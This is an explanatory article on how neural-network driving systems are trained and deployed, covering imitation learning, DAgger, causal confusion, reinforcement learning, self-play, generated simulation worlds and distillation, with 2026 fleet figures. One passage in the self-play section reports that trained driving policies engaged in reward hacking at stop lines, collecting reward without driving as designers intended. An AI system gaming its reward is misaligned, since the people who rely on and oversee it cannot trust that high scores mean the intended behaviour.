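# Learned driving systems and the people who program and monitor them

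## From written driving rules to trained networks

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car without moment-to-moment commands from a person. For about two decades, engineers wrote most of that software as rules for what a car should do in particular situations, such as at a junction, in a merge or behind a stopped bus. In the 2020s, several developers began using neural networks for much of this work. Neural networks are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, and they learn their behaviour from data, usually recordings of people driving. People still do a great deal of work around such cars, but little of it resembles writing driving rules.

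### The four stages of classic driving software

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older arrangement as a pipeline, in which each module works on the output of the one before it. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw measurements, which the software compares with a detailed map to locate the car. Perception then turns the measurements into a list of objects on the road, with the position and speed of each. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next several seconds. Planning uses that forecast to choose the car's path and speed, and control converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

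Take a car that approaches a roundabout in a country where people drive on the right. Perception finds a hatchback on the ring, coming from the left. Prediction puts the hatchback at the car's entry point in three seconds. The planner now reaches a rule that an engineer wrote, which in plain words might run: if the map marks a roundabout ahead and any vehicle on the ring will reach the entry within four seconds, stop at the line; check again several times a second; enter when no vehicle meets the condition. (The four seconds are an illustration. A real team would tune the number on test drives.)

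Anyone who knows the programming language can read such a rule. If the car pulls out in front of a van, an engineer can check whether perception missed the van, prediction misjudged its speed or the four seconds were too short, and then repair that one part. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider the main attraction of the design to be that faults are easier to trace and a team can replace one module without rebuilding the others.

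The rule above makes the car wait at the line even for a hatchback that is signalling to leave the ring. It doesn't cover a driver who stops and waves the car in, a ring with two lanes, or a line covered by snow. Each case needs another condition, and the conditions begin to interfere with one another. Engineers use the term "long tail" for situations that are individually rare but so numerous that a car meets one fairly often. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that teams can spend years adding rules for odd cases that human drivers handle by intuition.

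Modular systems also have a weakness where one module passes its output to the next. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that a list of objects omits information in the camera image. For example, a car represented as a box with a speed does not show that its driver's head is turned.

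The term "rule-based" only partly describes the older systems, whose modules often used machine learning, above all to recognise objects. In the 2020s, developers began using machine learning to choose manoeuvres as well.

### A controller made of weights

A learned controller chooses actions using a network trained on data rather than rules written by a person. Its core is the policy π, a function that turns what the car senses into what it does next, written as a = π(o; θ). The observation o consists of recent camera frames, the car's own speed, and the route. The action a may be a steering angle and an acceleration, or a planned path for the next few seconds. The weights θ are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, layer after layer, to produce an action.

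Training sets the weights. In the simplest case, a program feeds the network a recorded moment of human driving, measures how far the network's action differs from the driver's, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this for an enormous number of moments. After enough recordings of people waiting for traffic on the ring, the network brakes when a hatchback comes from the left and accelerates when the ring is clear. Something that works like the four-second threshold is spread across the weights, but the threshold itself isn't stored anywhere in the system, so no engineer can open a file and change it to five.

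Engineers call a driving system end-to-end when it is trained as one whole, from sensor input to planned path or steering. Guan and colleagues warn that the term has become overloaded, because it covers both networks that go straight from image to steering angle and designs that keep structured steps in between.

The best-known public account of the switch comes from Tesla. In August 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, live-streamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running the then unreleased version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Musk said that version 11 had explicit code for roundabouts and over 300,000 lines of C++ code, and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). This is Tesla's own claim, made during a product demonstration, and it covers only the code that chose how to drive. A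 car still needs ordinary software to read its cameras, run the network and pass commands to the brakes. Nebot and Berrio Perez likewise describe version 12, which came out in 2024, as a single network from the cameras to the car's controls, though they mention only "thousands of lines" of discarded code.

On the same drive, the car waited at one roundabout for two approaching cars and moved off once the way was clear, although it had no written rule for roundabouts. At a traffic light, it almost set off on red, and Musk had to intervene. A car with a written red-light rule can make the same mistake if its perception system misreads the light, but its engineers can then look for the stage that failed. For version 12, Kothari concluded that the network needed more training.

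### From ALVINN to large driving models

The idea is much older than Tesla's version. In 1989 ALVINN showed that a neural network could turn images of a road into steering commands. In 2016 the chip maker NVIDIA gave the approach its modern form with a network, later called PilotNet, that learned from human demonstrations to steer a real car from camera images. These early systems handled only fairly simple roads.

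One obstacle was that an image alone does not determine the right action. At a crossroads, a car with the same view may need to turn left, turn right or do neither, depending on the passenger's destination. Guan and colleagues describe how researchers addressed this by also giving the network a navigation command, such as "turn left". This made urban driving feasible in principle, but a car's errors could still compound once it strayed from the situations in its training data.

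Recent work has moved towards larger networks. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the term "large driving models", by analogy with the large language models behind chatbots, for networks that learn from the driving of whole fleets. They report that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to road works, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour, although nobody programmed those responses. Their account is somewhat optimistic. A network that copes with most road works may still fail at some, and its average performance is little help in predicting which.

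### In what sense the car directs itself

No programmer decided that version 12 should wait for those two cars in Palo Alto. Nobody foresaw the two cars in the rule-based case either, but an engineer had written the condition they met and could have said beforehand how the software would respond. In a learned controller, both the condition and the manoeuvre come from training.

The car directs itself only in a narrow sense. The passenger or owner sets the destination. Developers choose the recordings and the goal of the training, and they limit what the car may do. According to Musk, developers deliberately trained even version 12 to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. Retraining also happens at the developer rather than in the car. In the cycle that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the fleet sends selected data to the developer, which retrains the network and sends the cars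 a new version.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The usual terms for driving automation describe who must watch the car, which is a separate matter from how much the car does by itself. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed together, but a person must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and a person must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the car is driverless and needs nobody at the wheel as long as it stays inside its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places in which the developer allows it to drive itself. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

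A boundary on a map can define an operating domain. When Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened its service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, it limited the cars to a fixed area and expanded that area as it collected data from local traffic.

A driving system's SAE level does not measure its skill. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle the steering, braking, lane choice and junctions of a whole city trip, but it is Level 2 because the driver must watch throughout and remains responsible. Companies sometimes call such products "L2++", a label outside the SAE scale. Companies can move between levels quickly. Global Times reported that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng took eight months to go from robotaxis with an employee behind the wheel to passenger rides with nobody in the front seat.

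Driver assistance is much more common of the two. Global Times quoted a Chinese ministry official as saying that, by July 2026, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions and 34.2 percent had the more advanced kind sold as Navigate on Autopilot. These figures don't show how many of the cars have a learned controller. Many Level 2 functions only keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead.

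### Deployment in late 2026

Driverless fleets are smaller, but they had reached the thousands by November 2026. Waymo led in the United States. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the company filed two recalls, or formal corrections of safety defects, that month, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relayed a report of a planned fivefold expansion. Waymo's cars are currently off freeways because California barred them after several entered active construction zones, and the company then halted freeway trips nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo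 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Tesla had 1,556 robotaxis on the Texas register on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Of these, 822 were Cybercabs, two-seaters without steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car does not always carry riders. In China the largest operator is Baidu's Apollo Go, which was present in 30 cities by October and had passed 390 million autonomous kilometres, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Two of its rivals publish fleet sizes in stock-exchange filings. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) lists 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, and WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) lists more than 2,300 a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East.

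### The people around the car

A driverless service employs people at several points, even if its cars, like the Cybercab, have no steering wheel. A car with driver assistance also depends on the person in the driver's seat. By the time a trip begins, the programmer of a learned controller has written the training software, selected the data, and turned a goal such as "drive smoothly but keep your distance" into a quantity that training can increase or decrease.

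In a Level 2 car, the supervising driver is the customer, who must notice an error and take over in time, as Musk did at the red light. A safety operator is an employee who does similar work in a test vehicle or in the early months of a service. Tesla's operators sat in the passenger seat when its Austin pilot began in June 2025. More than a year later, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that the company's standard robotaxis often still ran with a monitor behind the wheel, so the word "Robotaxi" on a car doesn't prove that it drives without supervision.

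Once a car has no operator on board, remote assistants provide some of the help. They respond to its requests or suggest a path, normally without steering it. For example, if the car has stopped behind a lorry, an assistant can look at its camera images and confirm that the lorry is parked and that the car may go round. Remote support can be a large part of what a developer sells. WeRide says that abroad, local partners pay for the vehicles and handle other operations, while it concentrates on the driving technology and remote support.

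Investigators come in when something has gone wrong. Some work for the developer, and others for public bodies such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. In November 2026 NHTSA was examining nearly 3,000 Waymo cars after many incidents in which they had passed stopped school buses. The Straits Times reported that Waymo had already sent its fleet a software update in late 2025 to fix the fault, and that most of the violations happened after that update. The investigators want to find out whether the fix failed.

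## How a network learns to drive

Developers train driving policies in two main ways. Imitation learning adjusts a network until its driving resembles recorded human driving. Reinforcement learning lets the network act, usually in a simulator, and makes it more likely to repeat actions that lead to a high score. Imitation is still more common, and some recent projects start with it and add reinforcement learning afterwards.

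### Copying recorded driving

Imitation learning starts from a log of a person's driving, which records what the sensors measured and where the car went. A training program cuts the log into examples, each pairing an observation with the path the driver took over the next few seconds.

Suppose a driver approaches the roundabout, brakes for the hatchback on the ring and covers 6 metres in the next second. Early in training, the network's planned path might put the car 9 metres ahead after that second, an error of 3 metres. A loss function combines the errors along the whole path into one number, for example

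L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖pₖ − pₖ*‖²

where pₖ is the k-th of N points on the network's path, pₖ* is the driver's actual position at that instant, and θ are the weights. Developers vary the formula. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, a project at the chip maker Qualcomm, used a loss that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which keeps a few odd recordings from dominating the training.

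The program then calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. After one update, the network might put the car 8.99 metres ahead. Shi and colleagues began with a learning rate of 0.00003. They processed 96 examples at a time and went through 3.1 million examples 14 times, which works out at roughly 450,000 updates.

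A network learns to drive from recordings of people driving, and people decide which parts of the recordings to keep. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a Waymo network on about 60 days of continuous driving, after removing motorway segments and long periods when the car was stationary. If the recorded drivers tend to roll through stop signs, the network will learn that too, because the loss contains no information about traffic law.

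Imitation is popular largely because it takes less computing than training in a simulator. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that simulator training requires repeatedly rendering the world, whereas imitation needs only recorded driving data. Imitation also spares developers from having to design a reward.

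Each recording shows only one of several acceptable ways to handle a situation. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compared two automated expert drivers in the same simulated emergency-braking scenario, and the two braked at clearly different points. A network that must predict a single path for both gets the lowest squared error by averaging them. Averaging two braking points may be harmless, but if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it.

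### Why small errors grow

During this kind of training, the next example comes from the log, whatever path the network proposes. Engineers call this open-loop training. On the road, the network works in a closed loop, because each action changes what it observes next.

Suppose the network steers slightly too far to the right, leaving the car 20 centimetres closer to the kerb than the recorded drivers usually were. The training data contain few examples of steering back from there, so the network's next action is a little less reliable and may take the car even closer. The car is soon in situations that are missing from the training data, a mismatch that researchers call "distribution shift".

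Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let a drive consist of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε

The square comes from a worst case. At each of the T decisions, the car has a chance ε of leaving the expert's course, and after that every remaining decision may go wrong. At most T decisions remain, which gives T × ε × T, or εT².

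A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. If it errs once in ten thousand decisions, ε is 0.0001. The expected number of errors in that minute would be 0.06 if errors stayed isolated, but the bound is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. Since each decision adds at most 1 to the total, 36 is equivalent to 3.6 seconds of driving that is as bad as the scale allows. For a two-minute drive, the bound is 144.

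These numbers are a ceiling and don't predict how a given car will drive. A car that wanders 20 centimetres and comes back has a cost far below that ceiling. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost grows with the square of the length.

### Corrections from an expert

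The remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The procedure has a few steps:

1. An expert drives, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives and gets into situations of its own making.
3. For each of those situations, the expert states what the right action would have been.
4. The program adds these corrected examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

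The dataset gradually fills with situations that the policy itself causes, including its mistakes. This method's extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the one-minute example, that is 600 × 0.0001 × u, or 0.06u. If a mistake never adds more than five bad decisions before the expert is back on course, u is 5 and the bound is 0.3, compared with 36 for plain imitation.

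The comparison is inexact because the two formulas use different error rates. The ε in DAgger's bound is measured in the situations that the learned policies reach, where a low error rate is harder to achieve. The full result also includes a constant term and assumes enough rounds of training. DAgger helps most where mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong action leads to a crash that no expert could undo, u may approach T, and the bound returns to 36.

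Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve plain imitation, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. DAgger added about 1,000 examples in each round, and after 15 rounds the kart stopped falling off. They saw a similar problem with imitation in a Super Mario game, where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that only copied the expert often got stuck against one.

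DAgger takes up an expert's time and, on a public road, creates some danger, because somebody has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes and then label each moment with the correct action. Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid this at Waymo.

### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also copy an expert's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to brake from video. The first receives a view of the road and the dashboard, and the second receives the same view with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the light and the braking nearly always occur together in the recordings, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks reach a low loss in training, but on the road the first one never starts to brake,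 because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light. Recordings of the two occurring together can't show whether the driver responded to the hazard or to the light, but an experiment could. If someone switched the light on while the road was clear, the driver wouldn't brake, which would rule out the light as the cause.

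The dashboard light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also cite results from a realistic driving game, in which other researchers had trained the same network with and without a record of the car's recent path. The network with the record predicted unseen human driving better but drove worse. It covered a distance of 145, compared with 269 for the network without the record, and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3. It also had about twice as many collisions, although these varied too much between runs to prove much on their own. A car's recent path tends to reveal the driver's previous action, and repeating that action is usually a good guess at the next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

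De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the subset that leads to good driving. To choose between subsets, they either ask an expert about situations where the candidates disagree or let the candidates drive and compare their scores. They report that this took far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. However, their main experiments used simple control tasks and video games to which they had deliberately added the misleading cue, whereas a car's cameras supply many cues that nobody has listed in advance.

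### What ChauffeurNet added to imitation

ChauffeurNet is a good historical test of pure copying because Bansal and colleagues made the task easier. A separate perception system gave the network a top-down picture, 80 metres on each side, showing the road, the route, the traffic lights and a box for every vehicle, so the network didn't have to interpret camera images. Its output was ten points marking the car's planned path over the next two seconds. Even with 30 million examples to copy, it got stuck behind or hit a car parked on a narrow street when there was room to pass.

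Bansal and colleagues also had to deal with the copycat problem. The picture included a trail of the car's recent positions, and a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail showed that the car was already slowing down. When such a network is in control, the car never starts to slow down, so it never stops. They deleted the trail from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the sign.

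Against drift, they invented recoveries that no driver had recorded. A program took a real path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth curve back to the original route. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road. The researchers kept them, because the real recordings contained no collisions at all, and added penalties to the loss:

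L = w_imit Σ L_imit + w_env Σ L_env

The first sum measures the distance from the human's driving, and the second measures errors such as overlap with another vehicle or off-road ground. For a random half of the examples, the researchers set w_imit to zero so that only the penalties counted. With these penalties, people were again writing down part of what good driving means, but as terms in a loss rather than as instructions for particular situations.

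Bansal and colleagues then tested versions with and without these additions in simulation, using 20 variations of each difficult situation. Every version except the final one hit the parked car about half the time. The final version hit it in 10 percent of the runs, some of which began too fast for any driver to avoid the car. When the car started off-centre on a bend, the final version always got back to its lane, while the version without invented recoveries never did. These differences are large, although 20 variations is a small sample. The final version also drove a real car, but the researchers judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

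In a further open-loop comparison on 10,000 recorded examples, the copying-only version was closer to the human paths than the final version, although it drove much worse in closed loop. A developer who had looked only at the distance from human driving would have chosen the network that drove worse.

Recent work continues to mix copying with explicit criteria. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues trained their network to imitate an expert's path but not the expert's speed. The network rates candidate speeds for the risk of collision and for whether the car could still stop at a red light or a stop sign. The training target for stopping is based on the braking required. A car at speed v and distance d from the line must brake at v²/(2d), which is 2.5 metres per second squared at 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the line. The rating is 1 if the required braking is comfortable and falls to 0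 as the braking reaches the maximum. In a simulated test, this method raised the driving scores of two well-known older systems by about 30 points. It lowered the score of the strongest system they tried by a few points, but made the car much better at keeping to a speed the user requests.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the results of its actions. Training runs in a simulator, which tracks a state such as the position and speed of every vehicle and the colour of the traffic lights. The policy receives an observation of that state and chooses an action. The simulator then moves everything forward by a fraction of a second and returns a numerical reward. This loop repeats until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

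The aim is to find weights that maximise the expected sum of rewards,

J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes early rewards count slightly more than late ones. After a batch of simulated drives, the program raises the probability of actions that led to a better total than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. Many projects use an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

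At a simulated roundabout, the network sometimes pulls out in front of another car, crashes and receives a penalty. In other runs, it waits too long and earns few points for progress. Over many thousands of attempts, it learns to choose gaps that are large enough. People have to supply the simulator and the scoring rules, but they don't show the network examples of safe gaps.

A policy that begins with random actions would crash for a very long time, which matters when the network is large and each attempt is expensive. Shi and colleagues therefore trained theirs by imitation first. They then froze most of the network and used PPO to learn only limited corrections to its plan, consisting of a sideways shift at four points ahead and a change of speed. Their reward is short:

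r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − P

RC is progress along the route. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car commits a lesser fault. P is a large penalty for colliding or for running a red light or stop sign, any of which also ends the drive. The team ran 64 copies of the CARLA driving simulator in parallel and collected 100 million samples in about six days.

The tests used two sets of simulated routes. The first contains 36 drives of one to two kilometres, each with several dangerous situations. The network trained by imitation alone completed none of them without failure. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 25 percent and its driving score from 18 to 40. The second set contains 220 drives that average only 150 metres. An earlier system that used the same underlying model and learned by imitation succeeded on 67.3 percent of these, and the version with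 reinforcement learning succeeded on 68.2 percent. The smaller gain on short drives fits the theory of compounding errors, since errors have less time to build up.

On the short routes, the average also hides losses. The new version gave way and overtook more successfully than the same imitation-trained system, but its score for obeying traffic signs fell from 82.5 to 67.9 percent, even though the reward penalises a missed stop sign. Shi and colleagues ran all of these tests in CARLA, where the policy had also trained, so the gains may not carry over fully to real streets.

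Guan and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that reinforcement learning is most useful as a complement to imitation, for learning to interact with other traffic and to recover from the policy's own errors.

### Self-play

A simulator also needs other drivers. Replayed recordings are realistic, but a replayed van drives on even if the car pulls out in front of it. Vehicles that follow handwritten rules react, but in a narrow range of ways. In self-play, the policy being trained also drives the other vehicles, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

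Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, combined self-play with DAgger. They first trained a small teacher network by reinforcement learning for 25 billion steps. The teacher received the exact positions of everything nearby, which reduced the computation needed for each step. They varied the reward weights between simulated cars so that cautious and aggressive drivers shared the road. A larger student network then learned from images. The student drove all the cars, and in each situation it reached, the teacher demonstrated what to do next in a copy of that situation. This solves DAgger's practical difficulty, because the expert is now a program that can give millions of corrections, and nobody is in danger. In a comparison with a small image-based network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given score than reinforcement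 learning from images.

To keep the simulator fast, the researchers drew vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes, then adapted the student to real camera images afterwards. In a test simulator reconstructed from real street scenes, the student averaged 38.5 points, against 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human paths. With a simpler network the gain was larger, from 20.7 to 33.2. In the hardest group of scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the human-trained network scored higher, 32.5 to 21.6. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to its speed. It outran the attacking vehicles, while the more cautious student yielded to them until it got stuck, which is still a bad outcome. The collision speeds support their explanation. Across all the scenes, the human-trained network hit things at 5.3 metres per second on average, against 2.0 for the student.

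It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from self-play itself. When Rowe and colleagues trained the simpler network by plain copying in their simulator, it scored 18.6. DAgger with a single learning car raised this to 30.1, and self-play raised it to 33.2. So most of the improvement came from letting the student experience the results of its own actions, with or without copies of itself around it. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a teacher trained by self-play, alongside up to ten other vehicles, with a teacher that was the only learning car in its simulator, and finds no consistent advantage for self-play.

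Self-play can also produce habits that work only among copies of the same policy. Two such cars that meet on a narrow street may each expect the other to reverse in a particular way, but a human driver won't know this convention. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions "alien". They kept a simple reward for reaching the goal safely and added a term that pulls the policy towards human driving, using only 30 minutes of demonstrations. That is 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods use, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The resulting policies coordinated well with recorded human driving that they hadn't seen in training, but the recorded drivers couldn't respond to the car.

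*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) comes from a project that aims to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. It reports that policies trained without examples of human driving crossed junctions without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane in constructed tests. But they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. At traffic-light stop lines they engaged in reward hacking, collecting the reward without behaving as the designers intended.

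Even projects that avoid copying human drivers use a good deal of human data. Rowe and colleagues took their 335,000 starting scenes from recorded traffic, and the pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights in those scenes behaved as they had in the recordings.

### Generated worlds

Simulators that represent the world as boxes leave out fog, glare and debris. Waymo uses a more expensive method, its World Model, a neural network that generates scenes for testing its driving software. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to produce interactive 3D environments by training on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar measurements as well as camera images, so the driving software can receive the same kinds of input as on the road.

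Engineers can control the generated world by feeding in different driving actions to see how a recorded scene would have developed, for instance if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users. With a written prompt, they can change the weather or the time of day, or request an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded on that drive. Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for long scenes, which take more computing and tend to decline in quality.

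According to Waymo, its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads. The company presents the World Model as a way to prepare the software for rare events and to test it against them. It does not state whether the policy also learns by reinforcement inside these scenes. It supports its claims of realism with examples but does not report how often the generated traffic or lidar is wrong. Errors matter because a policy can learn from them as readily as from the accurate parts of a simulation, and a car that would fail on the street may pass a test in a faulty simulation.

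## How much of the driving is learned, and what checks it

Before a trained policy can drive a car, engineers have to connect it to the car's sensors, steering and brakes. They decide how much of the software between the sensors and the controls to train, and whether a separate system should check the policy's choice before the car acts on it. Tesla, Waymo and NVIDIA have made different choices, which are easiest to compare by following one camera frame through each design.

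Suppose the frame comes from the roundabout. The hatchback is on the ring to the left, and its indicator shows that it is about to leave.

### Tesla and Wayve: one network from cameras to controls

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, described one large network that takes in raw video and other sensor data and produces the car's next action. The network receives the roundabout frame along with images from the other cameras (each car has seven or eight), recent video, the route and the car's speed. It outputs roughly two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy put the rate at 36 commands a second, so a car at 20 metres per second covers a little over half a metre between commands.

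If cars with a blinking indicator usually left the roundabout in the training data, the blinking pixels can push the output towards acceleration without the network labelling the hatchback or recording that its indicator is on. An engineer can't confirm this from a list of objects, because the driving doesn't depend on one.

Elluswamy roughly estimates that 30 seconds of input contain two billion tokens, the small pieces into which such a network divides its data. A network with so much input can easily learn an accidental pattern. In a June talk also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) gave the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking, which is the same kind of error as braking for a dashboard light.

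The network can also identify vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, and reconstruct the scene in three dimensions. These outputs help Tesla's engineers train the network and investigate its mistakes, but Elluswamy explained that the engineers can detach them when the car is driving. He also said that explicit collision checks can supply penalties when the policy trains in simulation. These checks are rules written by people, and used this way they shape the policy's weights but don't stop the car on the road.

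Each Tesla has two computers with separate power supplies, and each computer runs a copy of the network. According to Elluswamy, the copies cross-check each other, and one can take over if the other computer fails. This protects the car against a broken chip but much less against a bad decision, because two copies that receive the same images will tend to make the same mistake. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy described no separate system that checks each action before the car carries it out. The supervising driver does that job in a customer's car, but a passenger can't do it in a Cybercab without a steering wheel.

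The British company Wayve also uses a single network from sensors to motion, but it sells its software to carmakers, so the network has to drive many kinds of car. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that the company trains one model on data from different countries and different vehicles, some with only cameras and others with radar and lidar as well. Wayve doesn't use high-definition maps. Kendall gave the example of a Nissan that journalists rode in around Tokyo four months after Wayve first drove in the city.

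Wayve's design may be less uniform than this suggests. Kendall himself said that developers cannot just add data and hope a network's errors disappear, and that the architecture has to be safe by design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but the newsletter found no technical details about it.

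### Waymo: parts trained together

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a model with three large parts. The roundabout frame goes to two of them at once.

The first part is the sensor fusion encoder, which combines the frame with lidar and radar measurements and reacts quickly. It outputs the hatchback as an object with a position, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. An embedding might capture the blinking indicator or the angle of the front wheels, although no engineer created a field for either. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo uses a technique from one of its 2024 research papers, in which each object has its own embedding.

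The frame also goes to a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, so it could draw on knowledge from outside driving. It is slower and would probably add little at an ordinary roundabout. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside the fire may be clear, but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

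A third part, the world decoder, receives the outputs of both. It predicts what other road users will do and produces a path for the car, such as one that enters the ring as the hatchback leaves. A separate validation layer then checks this path.

Waymo trains the encoder, the vision-language model and the decoder together, so an error in the planned path leads to adjustments in all three. The encoder therefore learns to pass on whatever helps the decoder plan. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, considers this end-to-end training because separate modules can still learn together.

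The embeddings contain details that a list of boxes omits. Waymo keeps the boxes and the road layout because people and other programs can read them, which helps it validate paths in the car, run simulations efficiently and score the results.

### Making a large model small enough for a car

The largest driving models do not fit in a car. Developers train a large network first and then use it to train a small one, a procedure called distillation. The large network, or teacher, receives an observation and proposes a path. The training program adjusts the small network, or student, until its path for the same observation is close to the teacher's. In a simple form, the loss is

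L(θ_S) = (1/M) Σ ‖π(oᵢ; θ_S) − π(oᵢ; θ_T)‖²

where o₁ to o_M are the observations, θ_T are the teacher's weights, which stay fixed, and θ_S are the student's weights, which the program adjusts. This is imitation learning with a network in place of the human driver. One advantage is that the teacher can propose a path for any observation, including simulated scenes that no person ever drove through.

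Waymo adapts its foundation model into separate teacher models for driving, for simulation and for judging how well the car drove. It then distils each teacher into a smaller student, because the teachers are too large to run in a vehicle or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles. The student in the car has the same structure as the large model. According to Waymo, the student keeps the teacher's superior performance, but the company publishes no figures for how much performance is lost.

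NVIDIA has published more about its teacher, Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion weights. The part that interprets the scene has 32 billion of them, and the part that turns the interpretation into a path has the other 2 billion. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry conference, gives about 2 billion weights for the version that goes into cars. The reduction in computing requirements comes partly from distillation and otherwise from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

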